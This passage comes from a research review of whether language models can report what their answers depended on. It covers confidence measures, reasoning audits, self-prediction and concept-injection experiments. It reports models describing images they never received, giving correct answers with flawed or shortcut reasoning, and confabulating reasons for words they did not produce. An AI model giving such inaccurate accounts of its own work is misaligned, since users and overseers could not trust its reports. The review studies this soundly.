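In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to the missing comparison. They gave models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to end each reply by naming any supplied information they had relied on. They then asked the same questions without the suggestion to see which answers had depended on it. Eleven leading models, without special training for the task, reached a balanced accuracy of between 0.50 and 0.66, which is the average of how often a model names a suggestion that mattered and how often it leaves out one that didn't. Random reports would score 0.50. Trivia questions with a suggested answer are very different from gene data, but here the models had to report on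 answers they had already given, with no visible conflict to help them.

### How much depends on the questions

Zhang and Li's agents could answer most of their questions without any data. The share of questions that can be answered this way varies widely among other tests. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models questions about images without the images. On six standard tests, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

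Some of that is ordinary guessing. One of the six tests consists of yes-or-no questions, and a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. Guessing can't explain the results on a test of microscope images with five options per question, where GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 44% without. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a large collection of chest X-rays. It outperformed radiologists on new questions by more than ten percentage points without seeing the X-rays, so the wording of the questions must have contained many clues to the answers.

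Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions to test whether models describe images that they were not given. On average, the models they tested did so in detail, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. A description of an image in an answer therefore doesn't show that the model received one. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on most types of question. They suggest that it stopped using hidden patterns in the questions once it was told to guess.

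*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on 522 visual tasks. GPT-6-astra scored 53.6% with the images and other media and 6.6% without them, so at most 12% of its correct answers would also have been correct without the evidence. Without the media, it answered only four tasks correctly on all three attempts but 67 at least once, as would be expected from lucky guesses. One of the questions was whether a musician could reach out and touch the conductor. With no picture of either man, the model correctly answered that he was "too far away".

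Agents that search for documents can depend just as much on what they find. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares agents on 366 questions where some found the key evidence and others did not. Those that found it were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. The successful searchers may have been better in other ways, but the 2.2% shows that agents could rarely answer these questions from stored knowledge. In *DeepStress* (2026), by contrast, agents that received only false documents still correctly answered many questions from HotpotQA, an older set of questions about well-known facts.

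Models can still rely on what they read when the material is familiar. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Nine models answered questions about both versions, and their accuracy was only 1 to 5 percentage points lower on the invented version. Only 1 to 3% of their wrong answers on that version matched the real article.

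This seems to conflict with Zhang and Li's finding that agents kept the old answer in 30% of runs after a reversal. But Tighidet and colleagues replaced the familiar names, much as Zhang and Li did with their codes, so there was less to prompt a memory. Accuracy was lowest when Tighidet and colleagues replaced about half of the names and numbers, and it partly recovered when they replaced all of them. Models seem to have the most trouble when familiar names come with unfamiliar facts. The good results on invented articles show that the models can answer by reading, but not that they did so on the real articles, where reading and recall lead to the same answer.

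Zhang and Li's 41% can't serve as a general rate because their 18 questions came from published findings and had few options each, which makes the answers easy to recall or to reach by elimination.

### Correct predictions that the text does not support

The depression audit by Xu and colleagues covers eight symptoms for each of 343 people, or 2,744 judgements. The interviews contained nothing relevant for 43% of these judgements, only partial evidence for 40%, and sufficient evidence for 17%.

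The overall figure mostly reflects one collection of short English interviews about distress. That collection supplied 79% of the judgements, and the evidence was sufficient for 1.9% of them. In much longer diagnostic interviews from a Chinese hospital, the evidence was sufficient for 74%. The clinical scores could still be right in both collections, since they may be based on information missing from the transcript.

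Xu and colleagues tested actual predictions on only 87 of the judgements, using three lightweight models and four styles of prompt. Depending on the model and prompt, 69.2 to 96.9% of the correct predictions lacked sufficient support in the text. When the researchers simply asked for a prediction, each model got 52 of the 87 right, and all three were right on the same 42. The interview supported the correct label for eight of those 42. For 28 the evidence was partial or absent, and for the other six it pointed the opposite way.

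These percentages reflect the interviews more than the models. Across the whole collection, 83% of judgements lack sufficient evidence. If a model's accuracy had nothing to do with the evidence, about 83% of its correct predictions would lack support. With the simplest prompt, the figure was 81 to 83%. Asking for a decisive quotation from the patient hardly helped. Correct but unsupported predictions made up 47 to 54% of all predictions with that request and 48 to 49% without it.

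Xu and colleagues judged whether evidence was sufficient by combining the verdicts of three language models, and this method never classed the evidence that a symptom was absent as sufficient. Every correct prediction of "no symptom" therefore counted as unsupported, even if the patient had clearly denied the symptom. The language models were poor judges in general. When the researchers edited interviews in controlled ways, human annotators recognised the intended change 80 to 92% of the time, while individual models did so 4 to 28% of the time.

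The main finding nevertheless held when people did the judging. Two annotators, who could not see the models' verdicts, labelled 120 of the judgements, and a third person settled their disagreements. By the human labels, an average of 79.1% of correct predictions lacked sufficient support, compared with 81.8% by the automatic labels.

An audit like this can show that a self-report is false without examining the model's internals. A report that the interview settled the question is false if the interview didn't settle it. But the audit can't identify the real source of an answer. A patient's remark about feeling tired, for example, might have influenced a prediction without being enough to justify it. The audit also can't show that a supported answer rested on its support, since all sixteen PECAM1 answers would pass.

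### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

Some audits examine the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) collected 10,734 reasoning traces from three small models on arithmetic problems, school science questions and HotpotQA. Three larger models scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and a trace counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. By this measure, 50 to 69% of each small model's correct answers came with flawed reasoning.

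Advani illustrates the problem with a model that has to find 15% of 80. The model writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, then gives 12 as both the result and its final answer. The answer is correct, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the 12 can't have come from that multiplication. A flaw in the reasoning trace may mean that the model reached the answer by bad reasoning, or that it reached the answer some other way and wrote a bad account of it.

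Advani calls the reasoning "fundamentally" flawed, which is too strong for a threshold of 0.8. A trace falls below that threshold if one step in four is wrong or one in two is partly flawed. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) suggests that the choice of threshold makes a large difference. It used a panel of models to check the reasoning of a more capable model, nemotron-3-super, on competition mathematics. Traces that led to correct answers had about one defect on average, but only 0.17 fatal defects. Traces that led to wrong answers averaged 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal. Advani's three models are several years old and have only seven or eight billion weights each, so the 50 to 69% figure is not a guide to the leading models of 2026.

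*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines whether stronger models replace the essential step of a science or mathematics problem with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or trying out numbers. On difficult problems, the share of correct answers that relied on a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1. Across all answers, right or wrong, shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems and 37.4% of solutions to the hardest.

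Ren and colleagues checked their automatic detector against 300 solutions that specialists with doctorates had labelled without seeing its verdicts. It missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. The detector undercounted shortcuts in this sample, where 35% of the solutions used them, and Ren and colleagues conclude that their reported figures are lower bounds. But with the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses whenever the true share was below about 30%, and most of the figures for individual models are below that. The actual shares could therefore be lower than reported.

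An answer reached by a shortcut can also be justified. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimates their size from the sixth root, tests nearby numbers, and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model skipped the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so a match proves that the answer is right.

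## Whether confidence separates informed answers from guesses

Asking a model how confident it is would be much easier than rerunning it on edited data, which takes time, or auditing its answers, which takes someone who can judge the evidence. We could then treat low confidence in a correct answer as a sign of a guess. This would work only if models were less confident in correct guesses than in correct answers that rested on evidence. Researchers have studied models' confidence for years, but nearly all of them have asked whether it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

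### AUROC within correct answers

A researcher would first set aside the wrong answers and determine which of the correct ones were informed, for example by editing the evidence. The within-correct AUROC then measures how well confidence separates the informed answers from the rest.

The within-correct AUROC can be very different from the usual AUROC, which compares right answers with wrong ones. In the earlier example with 60 coin flips, the within-correct AUROC is 1, but the usual AUROC is only 0.75 because half of the coin flips come out right. Suppose another model answers 100 questions about documents. It gets 50 right by reading and 30 right from memory, and reports a confidence of 0.95 on all 80 and 0.30 on the 20 it gets wrong. The usual AUROC is 1, but the within-correct AUROC is 0.5, so the model's confidence doesn't show which correct answers came from the documents.

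A model's confidence has a fair chance of identifying lucky guesses, because a calibrated model should have low confidence in a guess. It is much less likely to separate answers the model read from answers it remembered, since both are usually right.

No study appears to report an AUROC computed only on correct answers for either purpose. *SanSi* (2026), which presents a new decision model, comes closer than most. Its "evidence AUROC" measures how well confidence separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but it includes wrong answers as well as right ones.

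### What the usual comparison can tell

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced two measures that much of this research builds on. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "true" when it judges an answer it has already given. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly, as estimated by a probe before it answers. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. Both measures helped to predict accuracy in the paper's experiments, but they don't measure where an answer came from.

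Many researchers now ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which often works less well than using the model's probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives usual AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence, and 0.62 to 0.80 for confidence calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the AUROC was 0.56 for stated confidence and about 0.85 for both P(True) and the probability of the answer. One turn later, the AUROC had risen to 0.73 for stated confidence and fallen to 0.63 for the answer's probability. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that take images as well as text. P(True) averaged only 0.56, compared with 0.77 for a P(IK) probe.

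Newer models don't always do better. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify texts by their writers' ages. The correlation between stated confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. DeepSeek V4 stated nearly the same confidence every time. The task is unusual, but small open models also vary little in their stated confidence on more ordinary questions. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), they gave the highest rating in roughly 87 to 97% of their replies.

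These results do say something about lucky guesses, under one assumption. A lucky guess and a failed guess are the same thing until someone marks them, so a model should on average be equally confident in both. If every wrong answer is a failed guess, the wrong answers can stand in for the lucky ones. Write *A* for the usual AUROC, *L* for the share of correct answers that are lucky guesses, and *W* for the AUROC between supported answers and lucky guesses. Then:

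*A* = (1 − *L*)·*W* + *L*/2

The last term is there because a lucky guess is as likely to rank below a failed guess as above it. Rearranging gives *W* = (*A* − *L*/2) / (1 − *L*). If 28% of the correct answers are lucky, as in the earlier four-option example, a usual AUROC of 0.65 implies a within-correct figure of 0.71. When lucky guesses are rare, the two figures are almost equal. By this estimate, stated confidence in the studies above is at best a weak sign of luck.

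Confidence often fails to separate informed answers from guesses because models also make confident mistakes on questions they can answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had repeatedly answered correctly. They then added a short preamble before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model answered wrongly. In 10 to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

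When Simhi and colleagues gave Llama trivia questions with two different preambles, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size, so these errors were not just noise. The models were fairly small and dated from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current models. But any confident errors of this kind lower the usual AUROC without giving any information about lucky guesses, so the formula above would give too low a value for *W*.

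Simhi and colleagues also found that models gave many correct answers with low certainty despite having the relevant knowledge. Low confidence in a correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the answer was a guess.

Differences in difficulty between questions distort the comparison further. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) separates pairs of answers to the same question from pairs of answers to different questions. One certainty score ranked the right answer above the wrong one 80% of the time across different questions, but only 58% of the time within the same question. More than 99% of the pairs used to calculate a usual AUROC are answers to different questions, so the result largely measures whether the score is lower on hard questions. A within-correct AUROC could mislead in the same way if the informed answers tended to be for easier questions. A fairer test would compare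 answers to the same question with and without its evidence.

### Correct answers that ignored the evidence

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, came closest to the missing measurement. They used 452 chest X-rays on which a radiologist had marked the area showing a particular finding. They asked models whether the finding was present, then blacked out the marked area and asked again. They counted a correct original answer as grounded if it changed after the blackout, and measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its original answer.

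| Model | Mean confidence, grounded correct answers (%) | Mean confidence, other correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 97.9 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.3 | 93.5 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 95.0 | 99.7 |

All three models were less confident in the answers that depended on the marked area. Lotfinia and colleagues report only averages and their spread, without a statistical test. Treating the scores as normally distributed, which is crude when so many are close to 100, gives Qwen an AUROC of roughly 0.3 among its correct answers. That is worse than chance (0.5), because higher confidence would point to the answers that did not depend on the marked area.

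The method may explain part of this result. An answer with 80% probability under the model is easier to change than one with 99%, whatever the answer rests on. Some of the answers that didn't change may also have rested on parts of the X-ray outside the marked area. But the medical finding was present in all 452 cases, and a model that wasn't given the X-rays got 92% of the cases right by answering "yes" to nearly every question of this kind. A model biased toward "yes" can be confident and correct without using the X-ray, like the model that relies on the base rate for sleep problems.

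Better calibration would not make confidence a reliable sign that an answer rested on evidence. Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced each image with an unrelated one, and for 30 to 63% of questions, depending on the model, the first word or word fragment of the answer stayed the same. These answers tended to be more accurate than the others. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 73.5% of them were right, compared with 65.9% of the rest. A well-calibrated model should therefore be more confident in answers that did not depend on the image. With text, too, high confidence can be a sign of recall. *When to Trust Context* (2025) reports that when older models stated a confidence of at least 0.95, more than 95% of the facts were ones they recalled consistently.

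Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested luck more directly by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with explanations of varying quality. In the lucky explanations, the right answer came from a guess or a vague memory or, in arithmetic, from faulty working.

| Model and questions | Confidence, no explanation (%) | Confidence, sound explanation (%) | Confidence, lucky explanation (%) | Accuracy, sound explanation (%) | Accuracy, lucky explanation (%) |
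|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 85.1 | 94.3 | 83.5 | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 82.7 | 92.2 | 81.8 | 87.9 | 97.1 |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 74.0 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.1 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o, science | 92.5 | 98.6 | 90.2 | 91.5 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 91.5 | 93.3 | 89.5 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 92.4 | 99.1 | 83.0 | 97.0 | 54.0 |

Stated confidence was lower with the lucky explanation than with the sound one in all six rows of Kim and colleagues' results, and lower than with no explanation in five. The six rows aren't independent tests, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models handled lucky explanations badly, since stated confidence did not differ significantly between reliable and unreliable evidence, but that conclusion seems too harsh.

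GPT-4o's trivia results are the most useful here because it was right at least 96% of the time with both kinds of explanation, so comparing its confidence between the two is nearly a comparison within correct answers. Its average stated confidence was lower with lucky explanations, as it should be, falling from 93.3% to 89.5%, but an average can't show how much the individual scores overlapped. The models also had help that they would not have with a guess of their own, because an explanation that appeals to a vague memory is visibly weak. Confidence measured from word probabilities or repeated sampling rose slightly with lucky explanations, so stated confidence was the better guide in this experiment.

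### Whether confidence depends on how the model reached the answer

Confidence can only reveal a guess if it depends on what happened while the model was answering. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence in two small models, an ordinary one and a version trained for better calibration. Both describe an image, reason about it, answer, and then rate their confidence. When the researchers replaced the description with a substantially different one, confidence stayed almost the same in about 40% of cases for the ordinary model and 82 to 90% for the calibrated one. Replacing the reasoning had more effect, but the calibrated model's confidence still stayed almost the same in 34 to 48% of cases.

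Yang and colleagues hid some or all of the models' own descriptions, reasoning and answers from them before the models rated their confidence. Confidence fell a little as the researchers hid more of this text, then rose again when they hid all of it. It also did not reliably fall after a model had written "wait" or "let me recheck". A model can be well calibrated on average by learning which types of question it usually gets right, without using information about how it reached a particular answer.

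A model's confidence also depends on how the question is worded. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence rose from close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user to as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model. This is a problem whenever a model is asked about an answer it has just given.

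In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie had ChatGPT and Gemini (30 runs each) and 150 people play 20 rounds of Pictionary, guessing what drawings showed. The models and the people estimated their overall accuracy before playing and again afterwards. Both groups were overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, the models were more overconfident, while people's overconfidence had fallen slightly, though that drop could be due to chance.

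Both models were well calibrated when they predicted Oscar winners, while people were overconfident, so the models were not simply worse at judging themselves. They failed to learn from having played. The models are old, and they estimated their total accuracy rather than reporting on single answers. But a model would need to use its experience of the task in the same way to report afterwards that an answer was a guess.

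### Confidence inferred from choices

A model's stated confidence score may poorly reflect what it can detect about itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) instead infers confidence from models' choices in games. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how well a simulated teammate does on 50 questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. A model that can tell which questions it will get wrong should pass those to the teammate.

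Ackerman tested 17 models and compared their choices with whether they had answered the same questions correctly beforehand. He used partial correlations to remove the effect of surface signs that a question is hard. The strongest correlations were about 0.3 to 0.5, and they varied between sets of questions. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation in choices. Models relied heavily on the surface signs, sometimes instead of any internal signal. An earlier interim report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, gives question length as an example of such a sign and notes that the controls can't rule out others. Newer models did better, so the figures may understate what current models can do.

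Even a perfect score in this game would show only that a model can predict whether it will be right. Ackerman's Second Chance Game comes closer to testing what an answer depended on. The model learns that its earlier answer was wrong and has to choose a different one without seeing the original. A model that could predict its earlier answer would always avoid repeating it. To account for answers that would change anyway, Ackerman also told models that their response had been lost and asked them to choose again.

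Many models changed their answers more often after being told they had been wrong, but the effect was modest. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed an effect on both sets of questions that other strategies, such as choosing at random, couldn't explain. A model that can't reliably predict its answer to a question it has been shown is unlikely to know what it would have answered with different evidence.

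### What grading rewards

Most tests of language models give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests that check for invented facts would not remove this incentive, and that the main tests have to stop penalising "I don't know".

Right-or-wrong grading helps to explain why models guess, but it is less useful for predicting whether they would admit to guessing afterwards. A model that answers "B, but I'm guessing" gets the same mark as one that answers "B", so training on such marks doesn't teach a model to report its guesses accurately.

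Penalties for wrong answers would discourage some guesses. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A one-point penalty removes the expected gain from coin flips, but a model that can rely on a 90% base rate would still gain by answering without evidence unless the penalty were at least nine points.

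Developers can also reward accurate confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state a confidence *p* with each answer. The reward was 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is 2*qp* − *p*², which is highest when *p* equals *q*. Training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy hardly changed.

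Under this rule, the best confidence to report for a coin flip is 0.5, so such training could help expose lucky guesses at even odds. For an answer that is 90% likely to be right, the best confidence to report is 0.9, whether the model read the transcript or relied on the base rate. To reward a model for telling these two cases apart, a grader would need to know what each answer was based on, and an ordinary answer key doesn't record that.

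## Whether models know more about their own answers than observers do

A model might be able to report what its answer rested on. The report would be useful if it gave a reader information that the transcript didn't. Nisbett and Wilson applied this standard when they compared people with observers, and several groups have since made similar comparisons with language models. Most of their tasks test simpler kinds of self-knowledge that don't involve evidence, such as whether a model can predict what it would say or tell whether it meant to say a word.

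### Predicting their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about answers they had not yet given. In one example, the model had to imagine being asked which country comes next after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and give the second letter of the answer it would produce. It had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then asked the model the original question separately to check the prediction.

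At first the models did about as well as someone who always gave the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained them further (fine-tuned them) on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on unfamiliar sets of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To test whether the models had learned anything about themselves that an outsider couldn't, the researchers trained other models on the same facts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was 49.4% accurate on itself, and Llama was 36.6% accurate on GPT-4o. More training examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

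Binder and colleagues suspect that a model works out internally what it would answer, then identifies the property it was asked about. This could be useful here, because asking a model whether it would have given the same answer without the document is also asking about a hypothetical answer. But the ability was narrow. Models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or detect biases towards certain opinions in their own answers. Relying on a base rate from training seems more like having such a bias than like choosing a country with a certain second letter.

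Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question whether an advantage of this kind shows introspection. GPT-4o may predict Llama's answers worse than Llama does simply because the two models have learned different things. A fairer observer would be a nearly identical model, such as one that differs only in the random seed used in training.

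Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, without fine-tuning them. They took pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical and measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability. They also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its replies should match them better than they match those of a very similar model. But the correlation between replies and probabilities was no higher within a model than between very similar models, and it never exceeded 0.25 even within one model. The result was the same when the models had to choose the next word in a text, including texts made of random words, where no choice was right.

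This is good evidence against introspection in these models, but the observer was a nearly identical model with almost the same stored knowledge, which an ordinary reader lacks. If Llama's reports of whether it could have answered a question without the document are more accurate than GPT-4o's, they are useful to a reader, even if another copy of Llama could have produced the same reports. It would be more reliable, though, for the reader to give that other copy the question without the document and see what it answers.

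In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models, without fine-tuning, predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them. The tasks included predicting one of the first ten words of a reply and predicting a choice in an ethical dilemma. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance was 2%. The comparison did not control for similarity, so Song and colleagues' objection applies here too.

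Two other studies more directly address what an answer depended on. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about how their own behaviour would change if circumstances changed. Both improved substantially, but neither judged claims about itself better than the other model did after training on the same claims. Such training may therefore produce useful reports, but an outside model could also provide them.

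*Masked by Consensus* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. Overall, a probe trained on the model's own activations did no better than one trained on another model's. On factual questions where the models disagreed, the probe trained on the model's own activations did about 5% better. Those activations therefore held a little information about correctness that the other model's lacked, but a probe extracted it, so the result doesn't show that the model could put it into words.

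The temperature reports that Comșa and Shanahan accepted as minimal introspection are no more reliable than an outside observer's estimates. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a self-report should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use at the same or lower computing cost. In their experiments, as described in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model asked to write a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature, whatever the setting was, and another model that read the same text estimated the temperature just as well.

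### Thoughts that researchers inserted

Another approach is to change something inside the model and test whether the model can report the change. A model processes text in layers, each of which updates its activations. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded Claude's activations in response to "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the activations in an unrelated conversation. He calls this technique concept injection. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked Claude whether it detected one and what it was about.

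Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of the publicly released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the concept, so the model can't have inferred the injection from its own words. An outside reader can't do this task, because the prompt is the same with and without the injection.

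An injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Claude did not say yes more often. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found the opposite in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Injections increased its tendency to say yes to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater as much as they increased its tendency to say it detected an injection, so a general bias toward yes explained the whole effect.

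Claude's reports also depended on whether it knew what to look for. When Lindsey asked Claude only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised an injected concept. A user who asks a general question about how the model reached an answer gives it even less guidance.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on where an answer came from. He gave Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the reply himself, using a random word such as "bread". When he asked whether Claude had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. This doesn't require self-knowledge, because anyone can see that "bread" is an odd response to the sentence.

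Lindsey then injected the concept of bread into the activations before the reply. Claude became more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. He tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, and compared the results with trials in which he injected nothing or an unrelated concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect. Injecting the concept into the later question about whether Claude had meant the word did not have a similar effect.

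The conversation up to that question was the same with and without the injection, so Claude's report must have depended on its earlier activations. A truthful report about an answer's source would need this kind of causal link. But Claude had not chosen the word, so both its report and the reason it gave were false. If a model checks whether a word fits with what it was already representing, it can mistake someone else's word for its own.

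Another, less demanding explanation is that the injection may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural response. Lindsey checked whether Claude could still repeat the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it, but a model could repeat a sentence correctly and still misread its subject.

In a similar test, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to judge whether researchers had written the opening of its reply. The instructions suggested looking for abrupt changes of style and phrases it would not naturally use. A reader can also look for changes of style, so a correct answer doesn't by itself show that the model consulted its earlier activations.

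### Telling supplied words from generated ones

Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested it in six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. For some word pairs, the models received both words and had to copy the second. For others, they made up the second word. They then had to say where the second word had come from and how confident they were.

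When the question came straight after each pair, every model correctly identified all the words it had generated. Accuracy on supplied words varied, partly because some models had failed to copy the word. When the question came only after a whole block of pairs, the results reversed.

| Questions asked after a block of pairs | Supplied words identified (%) | Generated words identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
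| No feedback | 76.3 | 38.5 |
| Feedback after each answer | 56.5 | 56.7 |
| Average | 66.4 | 47.6 |

Without feedback, most models could barely tell the two kinds of word apart and tended to answer that the word had been supplied, though Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception. After the delay, confidence did not depend on whether the answer was right. In the shorter blocks, feedback helped Llama 3.3 distinguish the words, but it then tended to be more confident when it was wrong (AUROC of 0.34 for separating right from wrong answers by confidence).

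An outside reader could have answered every question correctly by looking back through the conversation, so on this task the models' reports were less accurate than the transcript. However, Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum context length at their software's default, so the models may have lost the earliest pairs in longer conversations. The models are also much weaker than the best models of 2026.

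Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, combined reality monitoring with concept injection. They showed six models an image, sometimes injected an unrelated concept, and asked each model what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was. Only Gemma-3-27B did convincingly better than when it was asked for the first word that came to mind. With a plain grey image, it detected and named the injected concept in 34.7% of trials without claiming to see it, and gave 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection.

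With an object in the image, Gemma's success rate fell to 2.7%. With the grey image, it reported seeing the injected concept in 22.7% of trials, and in 51% when the injection was twice as strong. A model makes a similar mistake if it recalls a fact but says it read that fact in the document. Gemma also often made the opposite error. With a slightly different prompt and no injection, it reported an injected thought for 93% of the images of objects, usually naming something associated with the object, such as "loyalty" for a dog.

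### Simpler explanations

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may pass introspection tests by using cues in the text. They re-examined experiments in which researchers computed a label for each sentence from a model's activations. The model saw some labelled sentences and had to label new ones. If the labels separate moral from immoral acts, for example, the model can get them right by judging the sentences, without examining its activations.

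Singh and colleagues repeated one such experiment with labels that had no connection to the meaning of the sentences. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would score by always choosing the more common label. This result is not decisive, because an arbitrary pattern in the activations is much harder to learn from a few hundred examples, even for a model that has access to those activations.

Their second re-test is closer to this report's question. In the original experiment, a model had learned one answer, such as Paris for the capital of France, and the prompt gave evidence for another, such as Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the model's activations favoured each answer, sorted the strengths into three bands, and asked the model to predict the bands. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the bands from two names alone, in this example "France" and "Rome",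 with nothing to indicate a conflict.

| Model and strength to predict | Always choosing the most common band (%) | Model's prediction (%) | Classifier with two names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, stored answer | 42 | 46 | 50 |
| Llama 3 70B, answer in the prompt | 57 | 54 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, stored answer | 42 | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, answer in the prompt | 57 | 42 | 50 |

The classifier learned from 450 examples and the models from only 30, so the classifier's higher score isn't surprising. But its results show that the names carry much of the information. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifier relies on how common the names are, since models recall facts about familiar things more reliably. A model asked whether it remembered an answer or read it could use the same shortcut, reporting recall for famous subjects and reading for obscure ones. Its reports would often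 be right, but no more often than those of a reader who guessed the same way.

Singh and colleagues added a third type of trial to tests of concept injection. They left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some subject. When the only options were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B often called these trials injected thoughts. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Gemma mostly reported no intervention. Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported an intervention with either set of options.

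Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect that something is odd but can't tell whether it is in the text or in their activations. The failure is striking because the manipulation was written in the prompt, where any reader would have seen it. But the researchers could not test Claude this way, and the settings that worked best for Llama inserted the concept at layer 2 of 80, whereas Lindsey's effect peaked about two thirds of the way through Claude. A change that early may affect the rest of the network much as a change in the text would, which would make the two harder to tell apart.

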